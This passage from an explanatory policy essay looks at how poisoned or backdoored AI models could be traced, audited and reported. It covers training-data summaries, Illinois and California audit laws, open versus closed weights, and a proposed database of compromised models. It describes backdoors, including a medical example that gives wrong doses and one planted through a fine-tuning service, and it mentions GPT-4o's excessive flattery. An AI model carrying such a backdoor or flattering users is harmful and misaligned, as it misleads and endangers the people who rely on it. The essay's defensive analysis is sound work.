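Providers have not given even this much detail. For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded four summaries from other providers and a similar document from Microsoft. The summary for the Swiss AI Initiative's open Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document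 for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33% and 25%.

Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised the brief descriptions that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published instead. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* suggested that companies were taking advantage of the year before the Commission could enforce the rule.

More summaries appeared once enforcement began in August 2026, but AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. Most named well-known datasets such as Common Crawl but didn't give the version. The version matters for tracing poison because an archive made before the attacker bought the medical website would not contain the poisoned pages.

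In late August, the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published training-data summaries (on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a more recent count, lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness.

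A better way to trace poisoned data would be for developers to keep a detailed private record of their training data and use it to answer specific questions. The Commission already recommends that providers tell copyright holders, on request, whether they trained on content from a particular website. They could do the same for security researchers, who would also need to know when the provider copied the site. This would reveal far less to competitors than publishing a full list, although researchers would have to trust the developer's answer unless an auditor could check it.

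### Independent audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of large AI developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the state passed the law despite strong opposition from the Trump administration, which objects to any state law regulating AI developers. Skadden also describes a growing patchwork of state rules for developers.

Starting in 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits of developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. An auditor with no financial stake in the developer must check whether it has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks and the Act's other transparency rules. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the findings.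 The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The plan must explain how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes, including changes by its own staff. An audit could therefore find that too many employees can edit a model. But the plan does not have to cover poisoned training data. A catastrophic risk is also defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, so a backdoor that gave wrong doses to a few patients would not qualify.

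The law would not cover the clinic's fine-tuner. The original model in the earlier example took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, roughly 1/140 of the threshold. A small firm that fine-tuned a much larger model would not need an audit either, because its revenue would be too low.

California has started by regulating auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a law that creates a public registry of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out "covered" AI audits, and they may not have interests that would compromise their independence. The law does not itself require anyone to commission an audit. A 2025 version of the bill, described by the California State Assembly, covered only audits that another state law already required.

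The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported AB 1405 and a companion bill, SB 813, as a durable framework for safety and accountability. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills and that Jerry McNerney, who sponsored SB 813, called for more oversight as the public learns of AI's possible dangers.

Supporters of audits can reasonably argue that an auditor sees things a clinic never will, such as training records and the list of who can access the weights. But with present tests, no auditor could honestly certify that a model has no backdoor. An auditor could certify that the released file matches the one the developer tested, that the developer recorded and screened the training data, and that a named scan found no backdoor. The certificate should also give the scan's known detection rate and the kinds of backdoor it can detect.

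Auditors could also test the developer's checks by secretly adding a harmless backdoor to a copy of the model and asking the developer's safety team to find it. If the team failed, its reports of "no backdoors found" would mean little. Success would be less conclusive, because a real attacker might use a different kind of backdoor.

Requiring audits from every fine-tuner would make many volunteers and small firms quit or publish anonymously. Requiring them from firms that sell models for dangerous uses, such as medical advice, would make more sense, however little computing those firms used. A clinic could then choose between an audited medical model and a free one with no guarantees.

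### Open and closed weights

In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models should be safer because many people can examine them. He also wrote that organisations want models they can run themselves, without sending private data to a supplier or having the supplier change the model. Meta was promoting its own open models at the time, but the clinic chose an open-weight model for the same reasons.

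Backdoor research partly supports him, since outsiders can scan a model's weights and activations only if the model is open. With an open model, the clinic can also keep the exact version it tested. A customer of a closed model usually can't do either, and has to trust the supplier to test each new version.

Weights are harder to audit than source code, and a developer can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Phi-4 and Apertus are both open-weight models, but in the study of training summaries, Phi-4's document scored lowest and Apertus's scored highest.

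Anyone can alter an open model and upload it again under a similar name. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues write in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that a developer can't take back weights once people have downloaded them. They were mainly concerned with deliberate misuse of the most powerful models, but the point also applies to a compromised model. Its developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

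The supplier of a closed model can replace it for every customer at once. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and restored the earlier one within days. Although the fault was accidental, the case shows how central control can quickly spread both a bad update and its repair to a huge number of people.

Third parties can also tamper with closed models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so an operator that buys a product built on a closed model may still depend on an unknown fine-tuner.

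Whether an open or a closed model is the better choice depends on whom the operator distrusts. If the operator mainly fears strangers who alter and re-upload models, it could use a closed model or download an open one directly from the original developer. If it distrusts the developer, an open model at least lets a specialist examine the weights. Neither option helps much against a well-hidden backdoor that the developer doesn't know about.

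### Reporting compromised models and paying for checks

An operator that finds a compromised model has no obvious way to warn its other users. California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets companies and the public report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Governor of California, 2025). Illinois will have a similar channel and will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

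These channels are meant for the most powerful models. In Illinois, developers must report an unauthorised change to a model's weights only if the model exceeds the computing threshold and the change leads to death or bodily injury. The law only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller models. The state will publish only anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2029, so the clinic couldn't use them to check its own model.

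Private companies share more practical information. VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malicious software, works with Hugging Face and plans to share what it learns about threats to models with the rest of the industry. The Open Source Security Foundation keeps a public database of malicious software packages. No similar database appears to exist for models with poisoned weights.

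A useful database would list each compromised file's hash, the model it came from, the harmful behaviour and a safe replacement. Other distributors could then search for the same file. Ollama, for example, could have searched for the malicious model it still offered after Hugging Face had removed it. Compressed or fine-tuned copies have different hashes, so to catch them the database would also need to record which models were made from the compromised one.

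The organisers would have to reproduce each reported fault before publishing it, because a competitor could file a false report about a clean model. They should also withhold the trigger at first, since publishing it would let anyone activate the backdoor in copies still in use.

Hubs and security companies currently pay for most scanning of public model files, while operators pay for their own tests. Many operators may therefore test the same model separately, or each may wait for another to do it. A shared test would cost less, but someone who downloads a free model has little reason to pay for a result that everyone else will get for nothing.

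Mandatory fees could discourage small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an estimate that an earlier version of the auditor registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Auditors would probably pass the fee on to developers, who could pass it on to operators and eventually to patients.

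Large companies that profit from shared models could reasonably pay most of the cost of a common database and of testing the most widely used files. Public money would be appropriate for testing models used in hospitals and other essential services. The clinic would still have to pay a pharmacist to test the assistant with its own leaflets and settings, because no central test would include them.
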